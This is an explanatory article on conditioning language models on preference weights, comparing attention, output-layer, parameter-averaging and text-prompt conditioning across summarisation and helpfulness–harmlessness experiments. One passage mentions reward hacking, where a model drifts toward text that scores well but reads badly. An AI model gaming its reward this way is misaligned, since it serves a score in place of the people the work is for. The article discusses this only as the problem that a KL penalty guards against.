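# Ways to condition a language model on preference weights: soft tokens and other alternatives to attention and output-layer conditioning

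## What it means to condition a language model on preference weights

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers usually train it further with rewards, which are scores that each rate its answers for one quality, such as helpfulness or factual accuracy. Developers often care about several qualities and must decide how much each one counts. Ordinary training fixes that decision in the finished model, while conditioning on preference weights lets it be changed afterward. The model receives, along with the prompt, a short list of numbers giving the relative importance of each reward, and its answers should change when the numbers do.

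Users of an assistant can disagree about how to balance two rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A fraud-prevention trainer wants full explanations of how scams work, while the operator of a children's homework site would rather the assistant refuse too often than too rarely. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) trained a single model that can adjust to different balances of these rewards, and asked it about popular manipulation techniques in marketing. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined and offered ethical marketing strategies. With equal weights, it explained scarcity and urgency, and added that fake countdown timers are deceptive. With all the weight on helpfulness, it described price anchoring (showing a high "original" price next to a discounted one) but still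 included a remark about transparency.

Helpfulness and harmlessness are a standard test pair because they often conflict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses separate datasets of crowdworkers' comparisons for the two qualities, and notes that they "often stand in opposition". *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives an example in which two answers explain how to become a serial killer. The more complete and better organised answer should rank higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness.

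Training a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements would avoid the need for weights, but *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) provides some evidence that merging the two early loses information. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Of the test cases that at least one specialist (a model trained on only one kind of data) judged correctly, the mixed models also got about 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This comparison favors the specialists, since a success by either of them counts, and the models all came from the small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families.

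### The weighted reward and the KL penalty

Write x for a prompt, y for an answer and R(x, y) for the reward vector, the list of scores that the answer earns. Here R = (R₁, R₂), for helpfulness and harmlessness. The preference weights w = (w₁, w₂) are non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the weighted reward is

w·R(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y).

Each additional reward adds another term. Weights of 70% for helpfulness and 30% for harmlessness set an exchange rate between the two, not how often answers should be helpful. With these weights, a gain of 0.3 points in helpfulness makes up for a loss of 0.7 points in harmlessness.

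*Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) presents a general form of this training and applies it to summarisation. The trade-off that a set of weights produces depends on the scale of each reward. One of the paper's rewards ran roughly from 19 to 29 and another from −7 to 0, so Wang and colleagues mapped each range onto the interval from 0 to 1; otherwise the reward with the larger scale could easily dominate the sum. Karouzos and Aletras instead standardise each reward across a group of answers to the same prompt.

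A model trained only to raise w·R can drift towards text that scores well and reads badly, a failure known as reward hacking. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages, over the model's own answers, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the trained model π gives an answer and the probability that the starting model π₀ gave it. The penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. For fixed weights w the training target is then

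V(w) = E[(1 − α) w·R(x, y) − α KL(π ‖ π₀)],

where E stands for the average over prompts and answers, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the pull back to the starting model. Wang and colleagues used α = 0.01 in most of their comparisons between rewards. They judged it high enough to prevent reward hacking and low enough to let visible differences develop.

### Training on sampled weights

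Developers could maximise V(w) separately for every w a user might want, but this takes one training run per setting. Training one model per reward and blending them later takes fewer runs. Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which blending two models' predictions fails. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) on the two rewards. With equal weights, the third answer scores 0.75 overall and the others 0.5. But a model trained purely on either reward never gives the third answer, so a blend of the two models' predictions never gives it either.

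Sampled-weight training avoids the problem by having one model practise on the whole range. If Q is a probability distribution over preference weights, the objective is the average of the earlier target over draws from Q:

J = E[V(w)], with w drawn from Q.

A training step in the algorithm of Wang and colleagues starts with the draw, say w = (0.7, 0.3), and a prompt x. The conditioning mechanism feeds w into the model by whatever route the designer has chosen, and the conditioned model writes an answer y. Suppose the reward models give the answer 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness. The weighted reward is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. With α = 0.01 and a KL term of 3, the total score r is 0.99 × 0.68 − 0.01 × 3, or about 0.64. The program then adjusts the trainable parameters φ by

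φ ← φ + η (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x, w),

where η is a small step size, b is a prediction of the score for this prompt, and the last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer y more probable. If b is 0.6, the answer beat expectations and becomes more likely under these weights. Had the draw been (0.2, 0.8), the same answer would have scored about 0.45, and against the same prediction the update would have made it less likely.

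The choice of sampling distribution Q affects the result. Wang and colleagues draw new weights for each batch of 32 examples, by default uniformly over all valid w. They report that if the sampled weights are tightly concentrated, the trained model's answers can barely change when w does. On a second summarisation dataset, they also tried a distribution that favours weights near the extremes, which could widen the range of outcomes but lower quality somewhat. Karouzos and Aletras start at equal weights and widen the range during training. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) train on eleven evenly spaced settings and see no obvious loss when they test on weights in between.

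Each of these schemes draws one w and uses it both to condition the model and to weight the rewards that score its answer. Karouzos and Aletras tested these uses separately in a nine-billion-parameter model, where w sets the mixture of two small trainable add-ons, and compared mean helpfulness across eleven weight settings. When the same w set both the mixture and the reward weights during training, the highest and lowest means were 1.93 points apart. The gap shrank to 0.14 when only the reward weights varied, and to 0.12 when only the mixture did. It also collapsed on their maths and rewriting tasks. These results come from one model and one mechanism, but the explanation should apply to others. Varying its answers with w earns the model no extra reward if the reward doesn't depend on w, and a model that isn't conditioned on w can only learn a single compromise for all weights.

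### Pareto front and steerability

Each setting of w yields one outcome, a pair of mean scores over many test prompts. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on both rewards and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates, so raising one reward from there means lowering the other. Wang and colleagues want a conditioned model to push this front outwards, so that users get better answers at every balance of the rewards, and to stretch it, so that changing w noticeably changes the outcome. Stretching the front is part of steerability, which is how widely, evenly and predictably outcomes move with the weights.

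Three measures recur in the experiments, and a small invented example shows how they work.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Mean helpfulness | Mean harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Hypervolume is the area that the outcomes dominate. *Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2014) defines it as the area of the union of the boxes that run from a fixed reference point up to each outcome. With the reference point at (0, 0), the region splits into four strips, each 0.2 wide, with heights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, so the hypervolume is 0.2 × 2.7 = 0.54. The fourth row adds nothing because the third row dominates it.

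Span is the difference between a reward's highest and lowest mean scores, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras call it a reversal when a reward's mean score falls from one setting to the next even though its weight rises. Helpfulness has one reversal, the drop from 0.6 to 0.5, and harmlessness has none because its scores rise at every step from the bottom of the table to the top.

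A model that ignores w and always scores (0.75, 0.75) has a hypervolume of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, higher than the steerable model's 0.54, even though its span is zero. The ranking also depends on the reference point. Measured from (−0.5, −0.5), the steerable model leads by 1.64 to 1.56. Hypervolume is attractive because if one set of outcomes dominates another, it gets the higher value, a property that *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) calls strict Pareto compliance. But hypervolume combines closeness to the front, evenness and spread into a single number, so a reader cannot recover steerability from it.

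Hypervolume can also be high in a real model that hardly responds to w. Karouzos and Aletras measured 0.820 on the helpfulness task for such a model, trained with both the mixture and the reward weights fixed, which was higher than when they varied either one alone. A wide span can also be misleading. On their maths task with a 27-billion-parameter model, a method that routes between separately trained add-ons had a wider accuracy span than their own method (0.767 against 0.483) but a lower hypervolume, because the extra range consisted of less accurate answers. He et al. check predictability with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when outcomes fall in exactly the order of the weights. Their own model and a set of models trained separately, one per weight, both averaged 1.00, but their average hypervolumes were 12.2 and 7.9 respectively.

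All these measures are averages, and results for a single prompt can differ. As the weight on helpfulness increased, the harmlessness scores of the three marketing answers fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8. The scores come mostly from reward models, which only approximate how people would rate the answers.

A weighted sum can rule out answers on the Pareto front, however w enters the model. If the third answer in the toy case scored (0.4, 0.4) instead of (0.75, 0.75), neither of the others would dominate it, so it would still lie on the Pareto front, and some users might prefer it to the extremes. But its weighted reward would be 0.4 at every w, while the better of the other two would always get at least 0.5, so no choice of w would select it. To address this, He and colleagues add a penalty for the distance between the mean reward vector and w, which makes the weights more like a target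 than an exchange rate.

### Where the weights can enter

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called its input embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, lets positions exchange information. It computes a query, a key and a value from each vector, compares each position's query with the keys of other positions, and adds up their values, weighted by how well the keys match the query. The second, the feed-forward part, transforms each position's vector separately. The vectors passed between these parts are called hidden states. Finally, the output layer turns a hidden state into logits, one score per vocabulary item, from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token.

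Preference weights can enter at any of these points.

| Place | What the weights change | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Words and digits that state w | Text conditioning |
| Input embeddings | An extra vector, learned or computed, tied to no word | Soft token |
| Attention in every layer | Extra learned keys and values | Prefix |
| Attention parameters | An average of one copy per reward | Attention conditioning |
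| Output layer | An average of one copy per reward | Output-layer conditioning |
| Chosen parameter matrices | A small trainable product BA added to a frozen matrix | Low-rank adapter |
| Hidden states | An added vector, or rescaled and shifted features | Steering vector, modulation |

Where the preference weights enter the model limits what they can change. Text and soft tokens leave the model's parameters unchanged and affect later positions only through attention. Averaged attention parameters change how positions exchange information. A change to the output layer affects only how the model turns already computed hidden states into token predictions.

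### The origin of the question

Wang and colleagues at Google first compared these routes in *Conditional Language Policy*, posted in July 2024 as *Conditioned Language Policy* and published that November in the Findings of EMNLP. They tested averaging all the parameters, only the attention parameters or only the output layer, with text conditioning as a baseline, and concluded that averaging only the attention parameters best balanced steerability and size.

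They did not include soft tokens in their comparison, but the conclusion lists "understanding other conditioning mechanisms such as soft tokens" as future work, along with automatic tuning of the distribution Q and rewards that combine non-linearly. For that phrase, it cites *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023), which used a learned codebook to encode reward weights for a robot's navigation policy. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts the same mechanisms to set a model's sensitivity to risk, contrasts methods that describe the weights in the prompt with methods that map them into the parameters. A soft token fits neither group well because it is a learned vector, as parameters are, but enters through the input, as a prompt does. Results for either group are therefore only indirect evidence about soft tokens.

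## Conditioning the attention weights or the output layer

Wang and colleagues feed preference weights into a model by averaging parameters. The designer picks a set S of parameters to condition, such as those in the attention layers. The model stores one copy of S per reward and a single copy of everything else. When a user supplies w, the program computes

θ_S(w) = w₁θ_S⁽¹⁾ + w₂θ_S⁽²⁾ + … + wₘθ_S⁽ᵐ⁾,

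where m is the number of rewards and θ_S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the copy for reward i. If a parameter is 0.10 in the helpfulness copy and 0.20 in the harmlessness copy, w = (0.7, 0.3) gives 0.13. The program puts the averaged parameters in the place of S, and from then on the model runs like any other language model. The averaging happens once for each setting of w, not once per token.

The model stores m|S| + |Sᶜ| parameters, where m is the number of rewards, |S| is the number of parameters that are conditioned, and |Sᶜ| is the number that are not. In full conditioning, S contains every parameter. In attention conditioning it contains only the attention parameters, and in output-layer conditioning only the final layer. For example, if a model has 100 million parameters, 20 million of them in attention layers, then with two rewards full conditioning stores 200 million parameters and attention conditioning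 stores 2 × 20 + 80 = 120 million. Attention conditioning therefore adds 20% as many parameters as full conditioning does (20 million instead of 100 million), and this ratio is the same for any number of rewards.

The copies don't have to be complete. Karouzos and Aletras, for instance, average low-rank adapters instead.

### How training separates the copies

Every copy starts as a duplicate of the same model, so w has no effect until training makes the copies differ. Let γ be the gradient for the averaged parameters θ_S(w), the direction in which they should move to raise the score. A small change in copy i moves the average by wᵢ times as much, so by the chain rule the gradient for copy i is wᵢγ. With the draw (0.7, 0.3), the helpfulness copy gets 0.7γ and the harmlessness copy gets 0.3γ. With the draw (1, 0), the harmlessness copy doesn't move. The shared parameters get their full gradient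 at every step.

For two rewards, a step of size η changes the difference between the copies by η(w₁ − w₂)γ. The change is zero when the weights are equal, and its direction along γ depends on which weight is larger. If γ were the same at every w, these changes would cancel out over uniform draws of w, and the copies would stay together. They separate only if γ varies with w, so that training changes the model differently at different weights.

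The same scaling determines how much training at one setting affects another. A step at w changes the averaged parameters at a setting v by η(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂)γ. Training at (1, 0) therefore changes them half as much at (0.5, 0.5) as at (1, 0), and not at all at (0, 1), so the two extremes can specialise independently. Training at equal weights changes the parameters by the same amount at every setting. These proportions hold for plain gradient steps. Wang and colleagues used the Adafactor optimiser, which rescales gradients before applying them, so their updates would follow the proportions only roughly.

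### The summarisation experiments

Most of the experiments used XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The summarisers came from Google's T5 family and mostly had 220 million parameters, with repeats at 60 million and 770 million. The experiments used three rewards. The first came from an entailment model, which scored whether the article supported the summary, as a measure of factual accuracy. The second was ROUGE, a formula that measures how closely a summary matches the human-written one. The third came from a model trained on the TLDR dataset of summarised Reddit posts, which scored overall quality. Short summaries score better on entailment, while longer, more descriptive ones score better on ROUGE and quality, so entailment conflicts with each of the others.

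Wang and colleagues compared their three versions with two other methods. Rewarded Soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a separate model on each reward and averages all their parameters at inference time. The formula is the same as in full conditioning, but no model is trained at an intermediate setting. The second method, text conditioning with sampled-weight training, put each reward's name and weight in front of the article and repeated each number five times, because some repetition helped the model respond to it. In the two-reward tests, the conditioned models trained for 30,000 steps and Rewarded Soups for 15,000 steps per reward.

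With two rewards, full, attention and text conditioning all largely dominated Rewarded Soups. Full and attention conditioning were more steerable, with outcomes spread widely and evenly along the front, while the outcomes of text and output-layer conditioning bunched together. Text conditioning therefore produced good summaries but gave the user little control over them. Wang and colleagues mostly compared the fronts by plotting them, without reporting hypervolumes or spans, so these comparisons are judgements about the shapes of the curves.

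They then used all three rewards at once and tested thirteen settings of w. Rewarded Soups did best with all the weight on one reward, where it amounts to a model trained on that reward alone. Full conditioning beat it at every intermediate setting. Attention conditioning was competitive with full conditioning, with about 20% of its memory overhead.

Attention conditioning also worked across model sizes. In the 770-million-parameter model, Wang and colleagues averaged only the first 12 of 24 attention layers and still got a wide front. Text conditioning depended much more on size. On entailment against quality, its outcomes collapsed to a single point in the smallest model and spread out much better in the largest. Text and output-layer conditioning both needed far more training steps than full or attention conditioning to become steerable. Adding the text prefix to full conditioning slightly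 improved steerability on entailment against ROUGE and made little difference on entailment against quality.

The largest test used a three-billion-parameter summariser on the TLDR posts, with 11-billion-parameter reward models. Full and attention conditioning again largely dominated the baselines. Output-layer conditioning still collapsed to a small region, even with the larger model.

The printed summaries illustrate these curves. One article reports that the audience for the Super Bowl peaked at 120.8 million. As the weight on entailment fell from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2 and the weight on ROUGE rose, the output-layer model wrote the same sentence at all three settings, saying that US viewers had watched the game "with a huge audience". The attention model wrote only that US viewers had watched the Super Bowl at the first setting. At the other two, it added that the game had attracted "more than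 12 million people", which is too low by a factor of about ten. Such an error might be expected when entailment counts for less. The output-layer model did respond to w in other cases. When the trade-off was between entailment and quality, its summaries of an article on the return of a wartime Lancaster bomber grew longer, adding first the plane's overhaul and then the plan to announce future flights.

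### Win rates and the sampling distribution

Reward models can be wrong about which summary reads better, so Wang and colleagues also used Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as a judge. They tested the 770-million-parameter models trained on entailment and quality on 2,000 XSum articles. For each article, a conditioned model and a baseline each generated one summary with weights of 0.8 on entailment and 0.2 on quality, and another with the weights reversed. Gemini chose the more concise summary from the first pair and the better, more comprehensive one from the second. It compared each pair in both orders, because such judges can favour whichever text comes first. A method won an article if Gemini chose it in both orders on both questions, or in both orders on one question while its choice on the other depended on the order.

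| Version | Win-rate margin over text conditioning | Win-rate margin over Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Attention conditioning | 16.5 points | 9.5 points |
| Full conditioning | 11.6 points | 4.9 points |
| Output-layer conditioning | about level | −3.1 points |

These figures are from the preprint. In the abstract of the published version, Wang and colleagues still say that their models dominate existing approaches on two summarisation datasets. Attention conditioning beats text and output-layer conditioning in both the judge's results and the Pareto fronts. It also came out ahead of full conditioning, which is harder to explain because full conditioning can average the attention parameters as well as everything else. The extra copies may have made training harder, or the difference may be noise. The test covers only two settings of w and doesn't check whether the summaries change smoothly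 between them.

For the three-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues drew the preference weights w used in training from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one, with a parameter of 1.0, 0.5 or 0.3. At 1.0 every valid w is equally likely, and lower values favour the extremes. With two rewards, one reward gets more than 90% of the weight in 20% of draws at 1.0, about 41% at 0.5 and about 57% at 0.3. Favouring the extremes could widen the range of outcomes, which is consistent with the gradient scaling, because lopsided draws do the most to separate the copies. On XSum, full and attention conditioning each performed similarly at 0.3 and 1.0, but text conditioning was sensitive to the parameter.

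### Mixing the outputs of separately trained models

Output-layer conditioning performed poorly even though it has the clearest theoretical motivation. For fixed w, the model that maximises the KL-penalised target V(w) gives answer y the probability

π*(y | x, w) = π₀(y | x) exp(κ w·R(x, y)) / Z(x, w), with κ = (1 − α)/α,

where π₀ is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The log-odds between two answers y and y′, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are then

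log[π₀(y | x)/π₀(y′ | x)] + κ w·(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)).

This is linear in w, so someone with the optimal model for each reward could get the optimal model for w without further training. They would average the models' log-probabilities for whole answers, weighted by w, and convert the result to probabilities that sum to one.

Methods that mix logits build on this result. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, mixes the starting model with a model trained under a weak KL penalty, so a user can choose the penalty's strength after training. Shi and colleagues applied the idea to decoding with several rewards the same year. Mixing logits takes more computation during generation. DeRa runs two models for every token, and Wang and colleagues found that it took nearly twice as long as their averaged models to answer the same 1,000 prompts.

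They compared DeRa with their own method on a single reward, made of 90% entailment and 10% ROUGE. To let α vary in their models, they blend the averaged parameters with the starting model's, giving the starting model a share of

β = (α − α_min)/(α(1 − α_min)),

where α_min is the weakest penalty used in training. The formula comes from the optimal policy above. With α_min = 0.01, raising α to just 0.02 already gives the starting model about half of the mix, since doubling α roughly halves κ. Full and attention conditioning matched DeRa's smooth trade-off between reward and closeness to the starting model. Output-layer conditioning was the one method that couldn't make the trade-off evenly.

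In practice nobody has the exact optimal model for each reward, so Wang and colleagues prove a bound for two models that each fall short of the optimum by at most ε. The mixture falls short by at most ε times a factor that depends on how well the models cover each other's answers. If one model gives some answer 10,000 times the probability that the other does, that mismatch can contribute a factor of 100 when the models are weighted equally. The bound also grows with 1/p², where p is the smallest probability that either model gives any relevant answer. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so the guarantee is very loose for ordinary text.

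### The three-answer example

The toy case with answers scoring (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75) shows the effect of poor coverage. The weighted rewards are w₁, w₂ and 0.75, so the third answer is best whenever w₂ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Without a KL penalty, blending the predictions of two specialists, each trained on one reward, never produces that answer. Wang and colleagues found that Rewarded Soups also failed to learn the best policy on this problem, while their own method learned it.

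A positive KL penalty changes the result because each specialist keeps some probability on the third answer. Suppose the starting model gives all three answers equal probability and α = 1/11, which makes κ = 10.

| Model | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the first reward | 92.4% | 0.004% | 7.6% |
| Optimal for the second reward | 0.004% | 92.4% | 7.6% |
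| Equal mix of their log-probabilities | 7% | 7% | 86% |

The mixture is exactly the optimal model for equal weights. It gives the third answer the highest probability because that answer is the second most likely under both specialists, while each specialist's most likely answer is nearly impossible under the other.

At α = 0.01, the value in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the result is still exact in theory but much more fragile. Each specialist gives the third answer a probability of about two in a hundred billion. It would practically never write that answer during training, so training would do little to correct the probability. If both specialists set the answer's log-probability 25 units too low, each would still look perfect on its own reward, but the equal mixture would choose the third answer 28% of the time instead of almost always. Sampled-weight training avoids this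 because it rewards the third answer directly at equal weights.

### Why the output layer is a weak place to condition

Output-layer conditioning uses sampled-weight training, so poor specialists can't be the reason it collapsed. A more likely reason is that the optimal policy is linear in the preference weights w over whole answers, while the output layer works one token at a time.

Call the prompt and the tokens written so far the context c. In output-layer conditioning, every layer before the last is shared, so the hidden state h(c) doesn't depend on w. The final layer multiplies it by an averaged matrix, which gives the logits

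(w₁U₁ + w₂U₂)h(c) = w₁U₁h(c) + w₂U₂h(c),

where U₁ and U₂ are the two copies of the output matrix. The log-odds between any two next tokens are the difference between their logits, so in a fixed context they move along a straight line as w goes from one extreme to the other. The slope can vary with the context. The preference weights can also affect later hidden states indirectly, by changing which tokens the model writes and so which contexts it reaches. But for a given context, the log-odds at equal weights are always halfway between their values at the extremes.

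The optimal policy doesn't obey this rule. Its probability for a next token t is proportional to

π₀(t | c) E[exp(κ w·R) | c, t],

where the average runs over all the ways the starting model might finish the answer after t. For each finished answer, the exponent is linear in w. The logarithm of an average of exponentials usually isn't, so the log-odds between tokens can curve, and can even rise and then fall.

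The three-answer example shows the difference if the answers are the two-token sequences AC, AD and BE, in the same order as before. The first token should be A when w₂ is below 0.25, B between 0.25 and 0.75, and A again above 0.75. So the log-odds of B over A must be negative at both extremes and positive in the middle, which is impossible for a straight line. With α = 1/11 and a starting model that gives the three answers equal probability, the optimal policy begins with B about 8% of the time at either extreme and 86% of the time at equal weights. An output-layer model that gets both extremes right would also begin with B only about 8% of the time at equal weights.

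Training would push such a model towards a compromise. Without a KL penalty and with w drawn uniformly, the best possible policy earns an average weighted reward of 0.8125. Output-layer conditioning can earn at most about 0.78, by getting one extreme right and writing BE everywhere else. A model that ignores w and always writes BE earns 0.75. Full control adds only about 0.06 to that, so the pressure to respond to w can be weak. Wang and colleagues suggest that their largest output-layer model collapsed because of a "representational bottleneck", and the straight-line limit could be one such bottleneck. The toy case can't show how often this limit affects real summaries.

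Attention conditioning avoids the limit, even though it also averages its parameters linearly. The averaged matrices Q(w) = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ and K(w) = w₁K₁ + w₂K₂ produce the queries and keys, and multiplying a query by a key gives terms in w₁², w₂² and w₁w₂. The w₁w₂ terms vanish at both extremes and are largest at equal weights, so the model can behave in the middle in ways that it doesn't at either end. Later layers make the response to the weights more nonlinear. Rewarded Soups has the same cross terms, but it trains its models separately, so training doesn't shape the effect of those terms. It relies instead on the empirical finding that models fine-tuned from the same starting point can often be averaged without much loss.

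### Conditioning on a risk level

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (September 2026) also compares attention and output-layer conditioning, but it conditions on a single risk level instead of preference weights. The risk level, written here as ρ, is the fraction of a model's answers, counted from the worst, that determines its score. If a model writes ten answers to a prompt and ρ = 0.2, its score is the average reward of the two worst, less a KL penalty. A low ρ suits medical advice, for example, where a rare harmful answer could matter more than the average one. Users choose ρ after training, as they would choose w.

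The mechanism differs from that of Wang and colleagues in one important respect. The model adds several trained changes, Δ₁ to Δ_K, to its original parameters:

θ_S(ρ) = θ_S + m₁(ρ)Δ₁ + … + m_K(ρ)Δ_K.

A small gating network computes the mixture weights m₁ to m_K from the risk level ρ. This step is learned because ρ affects the training target non-linearly, so ρ itself would be a poor coefficient.

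The main experiments used Pythia-70M on three tasks: finishing film reviews positively, continuing text without toxicity, and avoiding harmful answers. Training used the risk levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the tests included the values in between. Attention and output-layer conditioning both beat text conditioning, and attention conditioning did only slightly better than output-layer conditioning. However, attention conditioning added 0.74 million parameters, compared with 2.03 million for output-layer conditioning. This supports Wang and colleagues' remark that the location of the conditioned parameters matters as well as their number.

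The gating network may explain why the gap is small here, when Wang and colleagues saw a collapse. The logits in a fixed context are still a weighted sum, but the weights mₖ(ρ) can rise and fall as ρ changes. The log-odds between two tokens therefore no longer have to follow a straight line, which makes this version of output-layer conditioning more flexible than theirs. Passing w through a learned gate might help output-layer conditioning with preference weights in the same way, though these experiments don't test that.

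The harmfulness task also required little steering. A model trained only for ρ = 0.1 scored 8.48 when judged at 0.2 and 9.14 when judged at 0.8, while the attention-conditioned model scored 8.54 and 9.19. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations of around 0.2 across five training runs. One cautious model did almost as well as an adjustable one, at least at these levels, so conditioning had little room to improve the scores. With preference weights, by contrast, the best answers at opposite extremes can be quite different.

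Mixing the logits of separately trained models did worse here too. For each intermediate risk level, this baseline interpolated between the logits of two models trained at nearby levels. On the harmfulness task it scored 7.20 at ρ = 0.2 and 8.54 at ρ = 0.8, well below the attention-conditioned model. The attention-conditioned model also did better at all four intermediate levels when a separate language model judged the safety of the answers.

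With only one trained change, the attention-conditioned model's average score on the harmfulness task was 7.6% lower than with five. Sixteen improved it by just 0.4%, and thirty-two made it slightly worse.

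## Writing the weights into the prompt as text

Text conditioning puts the preference weights w in front of the user's prompt as ordinary words and digits. Soft tokens also enter through the input but need extra components, so they are worth using only where text isn't good enough.

The weights can be written in several ways. Wang and colleagues repeated the number after a label, as in "factuality: 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4". Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, wrote an instruction, "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each quality. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, used plain labels, as in "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". He and colleagues put a marker before each number instead of a name. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* mentions Personalized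 Soups, a 2023 method whose handwritten prompts could only express binary preferences.

A model receives a weight written in the prompt as tokens, not as a quantity. Llama 2, for example, splits numbers into single digits, so 0.3 becomes "0", "." and "3", and only the last token distinguishes it from 0.4. Each digit has its own learned embedding, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that a 3 has an effect between those of a 2 and a 4. If the weight is instead used to average parameters, 0.35 automatically gives parameters halfway between those for 0.3 and 0.4. With text, the model has to learn the order and spacing of the numbers in training, as well as the behaviour each one should produce.

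Even a model that can follow instructions needs training to use preference weights written in its prompt. When Lee and colleagues gave their prompts to a model that they hadn't trained on preference weights, its answers barely changed. Weights rounded to one decimal place allow only 11 settings for two rewards, so a trained model can learn each setting separately without learning to handle the ones in between. The model of He and colleagues seems to have learned more than that, since it also worked at settings between the ones it trained on.

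### Relative weights and target scores

The numbers in a prompt can also be target scores instead of weights. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach, which makes training much simpler. An answer has scores but no weights, so a developer can label existing answers with their scores and train the model on them directly, without reinforcement learning.

The method first scores every answer in a dataset and rescales each reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then writes each answer's scores into its prompt, to one decimal place, and trains the model to reproduce the answer. Bad answers are useful too, because the model learns from them what low-scoring answers look like. In a second stage, the method prompts the model for answers near the top of the score range, drops those that fall below a threshold on every reward, and trains on the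 rest.

At use, the program has to convert w into targets. Suppose that both rewards run from −3 to 3.

| Weights | Targets from a straight-line conversion | Targets from Yang and colleagues' conversion |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, −3) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (1.2, −1.2) | (3, 0.6) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |

The straight-line conversion sets middling target scores at equal weights, even if the model could do better on both rewards. Yang and colleagues found that it performed worse than their own conversion. With two rewards, theirs sets the target to the maximum for any reward whose weight is at least one half and scales down the target for a reward with a smaller weight. Using Llama 2 7B, they reached better Pareto fronts than Rewarded Soups and than models trained separately for each setting, in about a tenth of the separate models' GPU time.

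Later comparisons were less favourable, though they all come from researchers proposing rival methods. He and colleagues measured how well outcomes tracked the weights. The rank correlation for Rewards-in-Context was 0.78 on humour against helpfulness and 0.91 on harmlessness against helpfulness, compared with 1.00 on both for their own model. *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported that raising a reward's weight sometimes lowered its score. The conversion could contribute to this, because once a weight passes one half, its target is already at the maximum, and raising the weight further only lowers the target for the other reward. When Lee and colleagues rescored answers with reward models that no method had trained on, the front for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning.

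A target can be impossible to meet, whereas any set of weights has a best answer. For example, a dangerous question may have no answer that is both very helpful and very harmless. But a target can specify a compromise on the Pareto front that no weighted sum would select, such as the answer scoring (0.4, 0.4) in the earlier toy case. Choosing sensible targets also requires knowing the range of each reward.

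*Controllable Preference Optimization*, by Guo and colleagues (2024), likewise puts a desired level of each quality in the prompt, but trains on comparisons between answers. Gupta and colleagues object that this method needs every training answer to be rated on every quality, while the data for different qualities usually come from separate datasets.

### Comparisons that depend on the prompt

The strongest case that relative weights can work as text comes from Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind. Their method, Multi-Objective Online DPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Each training step has four parts:

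1. The program draws w, rounds it to one decimal place and writes it in front of the prompt x, giving x′.
2. The model writes two answers to x′.
3. Reward models score both answers, without seeing the weights, and the answer with the higher weighted reward becomes the preferred one, y⁺. The other becomes y⁻.
4. The program adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x′)/π₀(y⁺ | x′)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x′)/π₀(y⁻ | x′)]),

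where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point π₀. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the other one does.

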